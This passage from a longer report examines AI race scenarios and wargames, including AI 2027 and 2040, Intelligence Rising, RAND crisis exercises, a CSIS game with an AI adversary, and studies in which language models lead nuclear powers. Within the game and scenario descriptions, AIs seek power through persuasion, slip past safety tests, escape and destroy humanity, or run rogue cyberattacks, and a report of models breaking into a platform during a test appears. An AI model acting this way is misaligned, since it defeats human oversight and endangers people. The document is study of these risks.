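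AI 2027 describes China in much less detail than the United States. On the American side it has anxious researchers, ambitious executives, a hostile Congress, angry voters and a president who distrusts flatterers. The Chinese side is mainly one leader, unnamed hawks and doves, and a single company, and nearly everything they do is a response to American progress. If China were content to follow closely, as Karl Mueller suggests, the plot would still include plenty of spying, but perhaps no merger and less talk of war. No such merger has happened, which is slight evidence for his suggestion.

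A vivid account of a race might also encourage one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027. A reader in his position could conclude that a lead of a few months will decide who controls the future, and that America must therefore hurry. The writers say they are "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope their story does not come true. Readers may still conclude that America should race, although the plot is a strong argument against racing, since America refuses a treaty while it is winning and everyone dies.

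### From forecast to plan

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes what governments ought to do and calls its story "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Several companies in several countries continue to improve AI slowly under inspection. Kokotajlo told Axios that the companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

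An interview summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, makes the case that inspection could work. About 99 per cent of AI compute sits in data centres large enough to declare, and the monitoring hardware might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. A secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This would have to be mostly because it was short of chips, since it could copy the research everyone else published.

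The blog essay *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the plan's threat of "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could disable the other's large data centres if the agreement collapsed. Unlike the sabotage in MAIM, this would follow rules both sides had already accepted, though a government would still have to be sure that the other side had broken them.

People who want faster AI development have dismissed the fears behind the plan as doom-mongering, according to Semafor. A reader commenting on the group's announcement objects that the plan needs political leaders to believe by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and is extremely dangerous. Leaders who believed that would probably take over the AI companies, the reader argues, and leaders who did not would have no reason to make a deal with China. Kokotajlo's own team puts the chance of something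 like the plan happening at only 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent.

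## Games in which players run rival states and laboratories

AI 2027 sets out in advance what both Washington and Beijing decide. In a tabletop exercise, separate teams make those decisions, each pursuing its own goals without knowing what the others are planning. A player running China may therefore attack at a point where a written scenario would have China wait for a treaty. Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford developed one such game, Intelligence Rising, and the AI Futures Project runs another that follows the timeline of AI 2027.

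### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived the game after a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017 that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe a version with four teams. Two run the governments of the United States and China, and two run technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A session usually lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each turn represents two years and goes as follows:

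- The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
- Each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as blocking chip exports or hacking a rival. It can back them with the points it holds in military strength, political influence, cyber power and money.
- Each team assigns its AI researchers and computers to projects on a chart of future technologies. Some projects make AI more capable and others make it safer.
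- The facilitator works out the results of all the actions at once, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. Teams can keep their actions secret, in which case the facilitator tells only them what happened.

The American government has only two policy actions a turn and faces a presidential election every second turn, so it may have to choose between managing AI and winning the election.

The highest level on the chart is "radically transformative AI", which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Several teams often reach this level on the final turn, and a single unsafe system makes the game end badly for everyone. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, three separate deployments would all be safe only about half the time.

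A team can also win earlier by dominating the others. In one online game, this meant spending a full round three points ahead of every rival in military strength, influence, cyber power or money. The rule uses points to represent Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and it gives every team reason to worry when a rival grows stronger.

### What 43 games had in common

People played 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours in total. Afterwards, the three facilitators each listed the patterns they remembered, and a colleague who had not run any of the games helped them group their answers. All three had helped design the game. They had written reports on only 17 of the games, so when they say that something happened "often", they are giving an impression rather than a count.

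The companies almost always raced when research was public. They spent much of their time telling both governments how important safety was, but assigned most of their researchers to making AI more capable. Near the end, they rushed to fill the gaps in their safety research or tried to persuade governments to share the cost.

In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it would rather wait because of safety concerns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team chose to wait. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in or were training for AI development or governance, so ignorance does not explain the teams' choices. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many attendees work on the dangers of AI.

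Some teams agreed to stop earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often went better. The difference fits RAND's repeated game, in which countries are less likely to stay cautious when few rounds remain.

Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events across the games. Governments and companies both stole, mostly by hacking, though a Chinese team might also bribe employees of a Western laboratory. Late in the game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so a single theft could wipe out a lead that had taken years to build. Sometimes this led to negotiations or an attack, and in other games both sides simply deployed their systems.

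The teams usually formed national blocs. Players running China and Tencent or Baidu often spent most of the game planning together at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American companies also sided with the US government, but they wanted favours in return, and some agreed to build autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or friendlier regulation. They also acted without their government's knowledge more often than the Chinese companies did.

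In many games, the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The attacks included hacking, conventional force and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. Fighting never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and it gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy whatever AI they had.

The facilitators became much more worried about war as they ran more games. They think a losing state would feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already guaranteed its independence after the race. But they ask what would stop the winner from breaking such a treaty, which is the commitment problem again. They say the guarantee would need technical safeguards inside the AI systems, and each country would have to let others inspect some of its most secret work.

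The facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military strength, perhaps because teams could hide their cyber preparations. This supports Sarah Kreps's concern about uncertainty. However, players also treated hacking as a smaller breach of international norms than armed force, so they may have used it more freely.

Taiwan came up often but didn't decide the outcome. In around a third of the most recent games, Chinese forces seized the island's chip factories. This set Western companies back significantly, but AI development continued and relations worsened.

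Only a few games produced a treaty to slow AI or develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial AI research cheated. Treaties that players drafted in a hurry at the end mostly failed. The best results came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict inspections.

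American elections also threatened agreements. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new government often abandoned its predecessor's strategy. But even American players had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's, so some of this instability may come from how players imagined their opponents.

### How one treaty failed

In one online game, the American team spent six game years persuading China, Alphabet and Tencent to stop almost all work on more capable AI. The talks also helped contain a naval clash near Taiwan, because the treaty could not go ahead without peace.

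However, the treaty had no referee, and companies outside it continued their research. China had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn and was close to winning the game with it. To stop China from winning, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on cyber weapons. Alphabet instead began openly developing AGI. Its player reasoned that if anyone was going to build AGI, it should be the company that had done the most safety research.

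China responded with cyberattacks and a conventional attack on Alphabet's headquarters in California, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. A coalition led by China still won, because its cyber power was spread over many places. With no serious rival left, China spent years checking its most advanced AI before deploying it, and a dice roll determined that the system was safe. This is nearly an exception to the rule that no team waits, and it fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that is far enough ahead can be careful.

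Some of the crisis came from the players. The player running China had played before, expected the others to be trusting, and planned from the start to exploit that. Alphabet's player wanted to keep the AGI project secret but did not understand how secret actions worked. The American players had about two minutes to respond.

If Alphabet had successfully hidden the project, China would have had no reason to attack at that moment and might have learned about the AGI only after Alphabet deployed it. Secrecy could therefore have prevented this war, while also removing any chance for the other teams to object.

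### A session in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* is a reporter's eyewitness account of 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers playing Intelligence Rising in Paris. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. In the game, human-level AI was within reach by 2027, but no team had spent anything on safety that turn. The moderator warned that without cooperation, a catastrophe would eventually happen.

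The teams kept racing, and one eventually chose to deploy a powerful model without being sure it was safe. In the story told around that decision, the model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the session, said he hoped players would leave with a "more visceral sense" of how fast things could go wrong. TIME points out that the rules build in the designers' belief that AI will be fast and dangerous.

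Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the magazine that in planning meetings he began in 2022, American officials also played out American and Chinese moves against each other to see how a race might develop. The details are classified, and he would not say how the exercises ended.

### When the AI has a player of its own

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one player takes the role of the AI. Steven Adler played it in a session of about a dozen people, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Others played the American president and the president's chief of staff, while one character stood for the whole AI safety community. Players in other sessions have represented China, Europe and the leading laboratories. Each round lasts half an hour and covers a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable at the pace described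 in the AI 2027 scenario.

Dice determine the AI's goals. In Adler's session, they produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good, though it was not evil. The other players had to decide how far to trust the AI without knowing its goals, much as the committee in AI 2027 does with Agent-4. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, admits that his plans were probably worse than anything a superintelligence would think of.

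In another session, the AI sought power but respected certain ethical limits. The laboratories' safety tests did not expose it because they were designed mainly to catch flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. It gained influence largely through persuasion. Once AI advice was good enough, no important leader could do without it, and the AI could exploit any quarrel between people. Players under its influence could rewrite the document that set out how it should behave.

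One participant doubted that real AI would be as persuasive as it is in these games. The games may therefore make the AI too persuasive, and also too weak a strategist because a human plays it. It is hard to say which error matters more.

Physical control of the computers also mattered during a power struggle inside an American laboratory, because the AI gave high priority to its operator's standing instructions and whoever controlled the machines could change what it did. Copies with different instructions often came into conflict. One laboratory's copies made up about 20 per cent of all AI at the start and more than half at one point, so the winner of the power struggle could direct a large share of the world's AI.

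Such struggles may help to explain why some of these exercises end with one person taking over the world. Many do, according to the description of *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, an episode of the Win-Win podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo. The description gives no count, so "many" could mean a fifth of the games or most of them.

### One pause that worked and one that did not

In two sessions of the AI Futures exercise, one superpower took the dangers of AI very seriously. In the first, the American government was far more worried and competent than the organisers expect the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily. The agreement resembles the plan in *AI 2040*, which Lawfare, a national security publication, describes as an example of "scenario scrutiny", or testing a policy by working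 out in detail how it might unfold.

In the second session, China was the country that was both worried and competent. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players behaved roughly as the organisers expect their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

A participant in both games attributed the difference to what each country could expect if talks failed. The United States had more compute, so without a deal it would probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China would probably lose, so in the first game it was willing to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing Washington to support it. In the second game, China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and not very worried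 about AI takeover.

It matters which country proposes a pause. Suppose the United States expects a payoff of 70 from racing and 60 from a pause, while China expects 10 from racing and 40 from a pause. China would gain 30 from a pause, but the United States would lose 10, so it refuses. If American leaders become more afraid of losing control and value the race at only 50, both countries prefer the pause. China's fear cannot produce that result by itself. China would also have to offer the United States something worth more than 10 or lower the American payoff from racing.

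Supporters of MAIM expect it to discourage racing because the weaker side can gain influence by threatening sabotage. In the second game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute, but the AIs still won. The strikes also made Taiwan's factories a more valuable prize, because their output became a larger share of the remaining compute. If the world's compute equals 30 months of Taiwan's production, one month's production is about 3 per cent of the total. If missiles destroy two-thirds of that compute, one month's production is 10 per cent of what remains.

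The comparison rests on only one game of each kind, and dice set the AI's goals. If an AI had an even chance of getting safe goals and nothing else affected the outcome, two games would end differently half the time. The explanation about bargaining power is more convincing than the results alone, because it accounts for the players' refusal of the Chinese offer, which came before anyone knew how the game would end.

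The second game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build a coalition or close the gap in compute. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, and he would like to try again with a player who pushes harder for an early deal.

### What the rules decide in advance

Both games suggest that agreements are most likely to succeed when they begin early, and that American support matters a great deal. In both, the US government was often the main obstacle to caution. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that players usually portrayed China as more consistent than the United States in reducing catastrophic risk, and in the AI Futures game the American side would not accept a pause.

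These portrayals may reflect the players more than Beijing. Nearly all the in-person games of Intelligence Rising took place in Europe or the United States, and many players were less comfortable playing China than a Western government or company. In AI 2027, too, a cautious China seeks a treaty and the United States refuses. But AI 2027 drew on earlier exercises, and the current exercise uses its timetable, so the agreement between the scenario and the exercises is not independent evidence.

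The designs also make some results more likely before anyone starts to play.

| Result | How the design favours it |
|---|---|
| Governments fall behind companies | The designers of Intelligence Rising let companies race ahead unless governments regulate or plan early |
| China takes over its AI companies more easily | An American government that tries to do so must pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts |
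| Treaties collapse | The facilitator can offer every party a secret chance to cheat |
| A crisis comes within a few years | Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI progress faster than its designers expected, and the AI Futures exercise follows AI 2027 |
| Smaller countries have little influence | Intelligence Rising has no teams for them, because early trials suggested that they rarely changed the outcome |

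Not all of these choices make a game unrealistic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues exaggerated the pace for effect in 2019 and were surprised to find it closer to what followed than their own forecasts. An American president would also plausibly meet more resistance than a Chinese leader when taking over a company. But the evidence for both choices comes from outside the game, and repeating the result in 43 sessions does not strengthen it.

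The results that depend on players' free choices are more informative. Nobody told the Chinese teams to sit together, and the facilitators offered players the chance to delay a dangerous deployment. But even those choices depended on what counted as winning. In the online game whose treaty failed, either one of the four teams won or everyone lost, with no option for a shared victory. One American player favoured cooperation early on but then felt pressure to gamble on AGI because letting China win seemed worse. That player later asked for a version with a shared victory, which would help show how much of the racing comes from the scoring.

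## Crisis exercises with officials, and how far exercises can be trusted

In games such as Intelligence Rising, a few players decide the course of an entire AI race in an afternoon. In a real crisis, most officials would only read an incomplete intelligence report, sit in a meeting and advise a president or prime minister. Since 2025, several institutions have asked current and former officials to rehearse such meetings using invented AI crises.

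### How RAND's exercises work

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. Each player speaks for one department or agency, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a two-hour session with two turns:

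- In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss what it means, consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do.
- In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players make new recommendations.
- At the end, they look back at their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

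This type of exercise predates its use for AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier one, in which security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through a hypothetical crisis. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

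Smith and colleagues expect crises to shape American policy on AGI more than laws passed in advance will, because nobody knows what form AGI's effects will take. Notetakers at the exercises therefore record the questions players tried to answer, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the plans they wanted to have ready.

All the players are on the American side, and RAND writes the second turn in advance. If the players recommend threatening China, no one plays China's response, and the crisis continues much as it would have if they had recommended talks. The exercises can therefore show how American advisers might choose a first move, but not whether that move would lead to war.

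### A Chinese moonshot and an American claim

RAND's reports on these exercises all share the title *Infinite Potential*. The one by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) covers six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to an AI race. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its system has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

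The players had to judge whether China could meet its deadline and whether the company was right about its own system. They also wanted a quick way to find out whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

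Some players worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity, and wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Others put safety first and would have given up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

These disagreements support Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about AGI affect the risk of preventive attack. The players in each room had the same briefing, so the facts of the scenario cannot explain why they disagreed. But the exercise does not prove that belief in a first-mover advantage made anyone aggressive. A player who already distrusted China might have found it easier to believe that losing the race would be fatal, and might have favoured a tough response anyway.

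The players often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and they suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. Washington could start all of these on its own, but an understanding with China requires a Chinese response, which the exercise cannot provide. The format may therefore make racing look more practical than negotiation.

The scenario is also out of date. For 2026 alone, four American companies planned to spend more than three times the scenario's $200 billion. That sum would still be huge for China, but players today might be less likely to think it could win the race.

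RAND has also run a scenario called Cyber Surprise six times. In it, China suddenly gains a lead in cyber capability, which puts the United States in the position of the declining state in the bargaining theory of war.

### When nobody knows who attacked

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack takes over driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players do not know who is responsible. Over four runs in the spring of 2025, Smith and colleagues found that the recommended response depended mainly on whom the players suspected.

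| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Suppose mobilising against an innocent China would do 10 units of harm, because the two countries could no longer contain the AI together, and cooperating with a guilty China would do 6. Mobilising is then the better choice only if officials are more than about 63 per cent sure that China is guilty. If they also fear that a guilty China will attack again, the harm from cooperating with it might rise to 15, and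 the threshold would fall to 40 per cent. The players reacted in much this way, and said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

These reactions are a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that anonymous sabotage can still deter under MAIM. A government that cannot identify its attacker may blame its main rival and prepare for war, even if that rival had no part in the attack.

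In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories. Every group said that cooperation with China was vital and that a private channel for discussing rogue AI should already exist. They wanted to counterattack but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate a response. In two groups, players argued over whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because vigilantes might also wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

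Players in every run wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks. But RAND had left the culprit out of the first briefing, so this is weaker evidence for that priority than it seems. Players given other scenarios had other priorities. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and several states and groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated what would deter or provoke these states and groups, but most urgently asked for better disease monitoring. In 26 games about economic disruption (Sytsma 2026), players warned that AGI could destroy jobs faster than existing safety nets could handle.

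### Lawmakers against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held an exercise for members of two committees of the House of Representatives. A bipartisan group played the American side, and an AI agent called Red Kraken made China's moves. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The designers' account, *Red Kraken*, presents the exercise partly as a response to news that month that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

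The war game described in Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* begins in the summer of 2027 with a Chinese military exercise that in effect quarantines Taiwan. American officials in the scenario cannot tell whether Beijing is applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. They also suspect Chinese hackers are attacking the ports and railways that American forces would need.

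Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets and won a target by having three more tokens on it than its opponent. Five targets were traditional, such as ports, airports and freight railways. The other five involved AI and the data behind it, such as logistics software or prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions.

In the first move, the American players spread their defences widely, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In the second move, it attacked ports again, along with commercial software that shippers and the military both use. By the third move, it was corrupting the data that AI systems use to forecast demand and schedule cargo. CSIS concludes that China could slow an American mobilisation while leaving American officials unsure whether an attack had begun.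 They might escalate if they mistook such a delaying operation for the start of a war, or respond too late if they waited for certainty.

The rules partly explain the result. According to CSIS, Red Kraken responded to the Americans' choices, and moving second gives any attacker an advantage. Suppose each side has 20 tokens to spread over ten targets. If the defenders put two on every target, the attacker can win four targets by putting five on each. If the defenders put five on each of four targets, the attacker can win the other six with three each. The defenders lose targets either way, so the exercise is better evidence about which systems are exposed than about how well Congress or China would perform.

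CSIS also says the game showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing. The attack on ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government. But Red Kraken's designers had trained it on past Chinese operations, so the resemblance does not show that it can predict what Chinese commanders would do next. CSIS recommends that Congress fund more games with AI agents and work with think tanks such as CSIS, so it has an interest in the method's success. Defense One's reporter could not check how the game went, because the organisers asked journalists to leave before it began.

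In a US Army exercise with a similar premise, executives from 14 technology companies and members of Cyber Command faced an enemy in 2027 whose AI adapted its attacks to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people could respond, according to Breaking Defense. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, suggested afterwards that commanders might accept less human control in wartime than in peacetime. If they did, AI could make more of the decisions when a mistake would be most likely to spread a war.

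### A Canadian workshop and a secret American exercise

Officials outside the United States have considered AI crises too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. An earlier workshop in Ottawa dealt more directly with rivalry between great powers. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held it on 26 March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

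About 30 intelligence and security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day discussing five possible situations in 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe them as follows:

- AI progress stalls, and the main danger is that criminals and terrorists misuse what already exists.
- AI advances but falls short of AGI, and people gradually hand over decisions to it.
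- Two or more actors control superintelligences, and their competition could lead to an extremely fast and destructive "hyperwar".
- A single actor controls the only superintelligence and could become a global tyrant.
- Nobody can control superintelligence, and humanity may not survive.

In the third and fourth cases, the technology does what its owners want, but the race still ends badly, whether it is close or one-sided. The report therefore recommends that governments prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. If the leading powers will not cooperate yet, it recommends that other countries prepare agreements those powers could join later. It also suggests considering agreed procedures for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", which would make MAIM less likely to escalate unexpectedly.

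The Canadian report favours restraint more clearly than the American players in Two Moonshots did. This may be because Canada cannot win the race and so would lose little if it stopped. It may also reflect who wrote the report, since CIGI sent participants a background paper on the scenarios before they met, and the final text does not necessarily represent the participants' views.

Less is known about the AI race exercises that American officials held in the planning meetings Jake Sullivan began in 2022, because the details are classified. The officials had access to real intelligence and held real responsibilities, so their decisions might have been better evidence than those made in any public exercise. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI laboratories are also holding private war games.

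### How much a few runs can show

If each group had only a 60 per cent chance of recommending a particular option, all six groups in an exercise would still recommend it about one time in twenty. Four groups would all recommend it about as often even if each group's chance were below 50 per cent. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between its four runs, so the groups did not face exactly the same problem. RAND's published findings describe what players discussed but rarely include how many took each side.

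RAND invited people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and others whom they or RAND's experts recommended, so the players are not a random sample of officials either. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, and only seven had served as principals. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. The players may understand AI better than a real cabinet would, but most have never had to advise a president during an attack.

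Nobody dies if a player makes a mistake in an exercise, and it is hard to say how this affects the results. Some players may be bolder than they would be in office, while others may be more careful because colleagues are watching and nobody will reward them for taking a risk. The economist Thomas Schelling, who took part in Cold War crisis games, recalled that players could become absorbed enough to treat the crisis as one that might really happen.

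Exercises probably make action look more common than it is. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write that games strongly bias players towards action. An exercise also begins with senior decision-makers already meeting. In the history of nuclear programmes, several American presidents faced a clear threat and never considered force. A president who thought superintelligence was science fiction might likewise never call a meeting about it.

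The people who design an exercise usually also run it, decide which comments matter and write the report. RAND's donors for this work include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who have funded a lot of research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, but the findings also depend on which scenario is chosen. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control in Robot Insurgency because the potential harm is so large. That is a good reason to study the risk, but it means the players' alarm is not evidence of how likely loss of control is.

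### A crisis experiment with 115 teams

Researchers can reduce these problems by running the same game many times and changing only one or two facts. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer did this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), with 580 players in 115 teams. Jacquelyn Schneider, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, told The Record that she usually puts four to six people in a group and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister.

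Each team governed a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a piece of territory. The game included a milder crisis and a more serious one. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a weakness. They assigned teams at random to one of four versions:

| | Own system has a weakness | Own system has no known weakness |
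|---|---|---|
| Team can hack the enemy's system | Both advantage and danger | Advantage only |
| Team cannot hack the enemy's system | Danger only | Neither |

Schneider and colleagues found that fear for the command system created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons before losing them, contrary to what many writers expect. Teams took the greatest risks when they could hack the enemy. Overconfidence in that ability encouraged them to put nuclear forces on alert and to plan attacks on the enemy's nuclear weapons. Teams with a weakness of their own gave lower-level commanders or automated systems the authority to launch weapons, which protects a country against losing control of its forces but makes an accidental launch more likely.

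These results suggest watching the leader in an AI race at least as closely as the follower. Burdette and Demelash, taking a different approach, also judged that a state with a monopoly on AGI is the more likely attacker. The experiment also bears on the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage about uncertainty and speed. It suggests a further danger, that a sudden advance might leave a government overconfident in an advantage it had never tested.

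A secret hacking method, like a short AI lead, is a temporary advantage. It works only until the other side repairs the flaw, so its owner has reason to use it soon. But the two countries in the game had equal forces, and neither expected to be helpless a year later, so the experiment did not test the commitment problem that makes a large, rapid shift in power so dangerous. It also varied cyber weapons rather than AI, and people may react differently to AI.

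The same design could test an AI race directly. Researchers could tell half the groups that China is two years from AGI and the other half that it is two months away, keeping everything else the same. Suppose the shorter deadline raised the share of groups that recommended an attack from 30 to 60 per cent. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 40 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. RAND has held enough exercises to make such a test feasible, but its first 52 runs covered nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each.

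### Language models as heads of state

Eighty runs with senior officials would take years and cost a lot of money. Language models can play that many in hours, and they give written reasons for every move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that the more violent action was unintended.

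The models often bluffed. They sometimes reduced the violence, but no model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under heavy pressure. When threatened, they escalated in response more often than they complied. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95 per cent of the games, according to a figure cited by League and Dawson. Payne notes that earlier research had similar findings. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios, and Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

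Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a time limit. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was ready to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. A government that expects a rival to reach superintelligence by a certain month also faces a deadline. But six games is a small sample. If deadlines made no difference and each model won three games, the wins would still split this completely by chance one time in ten.

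League and Dawson got quite different results. They put models in charge of two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute and let them set their own goals. The models avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. Their game also let models write their own moves, whereas Payne's offered a menu. With only a few runs of each version, League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered, but they suspect that instructions to win caused much of the escalation in earlier studies. The same suspicion applies to human games, such as the online game of Intelligence Rising that allowed no shared victory.

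Running a war game more times does not correct a bias that affects every run. League and Dawson found that in a series of Napoleonic war games, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. It was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. Red Kraken might similarly repeat past Chinese operations in a crisis where Chinese leaders would try something new. Nobody can check a model's choices in a nuclear war against real decisions, because no two nuclear powers have fought such a war.

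Experiments with models are most useful for predicting how models would behave, which could matter if governments let AI advise them in a crisis. An AI adviser that recommended escalation whenever it faced a deadline would be dangerous even if human leaders were cautious. But the models Payne tested are several generations old, so governments would have to repeat the tests on the systems they planned to use.

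### Gaps and options instead of odds

Girven defends RAND's exercises by saying that their goal is "not prediction but preparedness". On this view, an exercise can succeed even if its crisis never happens, as long as it exposes a question that officials cannot answer or a tool they do not have. A single run is enough, because anyone can then check outside the game whether the gap is real, for example whether the United States has a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI.

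The same argument supports using exercises to examine options. Before the Robot Insurgency exercise, an official might not have noticed that the best response to a Chinese attack would rule out the best response to a rogue AI. The players also found several measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the cyberdefences of military systems.

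Exercises are much less help in deciding which gap to fill first, because each scenario makes its own gap look urgent. Two Moonshots calls for experts who can judge a claim of AGI, Robot Insurgency for better tracing of attacks, and the virus scenario for disease monitoring. A government that cannot afford to fill every gap has to use other evidence to estimate how likely each crisis is.

Taking part in an exercise may also change what officials believe. An official who spends two hours responding to a Chinese bid for AGI may leave more convinced that the first country to reach it will win. In Two Moonshots, players with that belief recommended more aggressive responses. RAND could measure any change in belief by asking players about first-mover advantage before and after each session.

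The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments to fund more experimental games about AI and nuclear weapons, so that before a crisis occurs they have evidence of how people behave. RAND may make a smaller change to Robot Insurgency by giving players in future runs a way to trace the attack quickly. If the players still cannot agree on how to treat China, better tracing alone will not solve the problem they identified.

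## What laboratories have done as their models grew stronger

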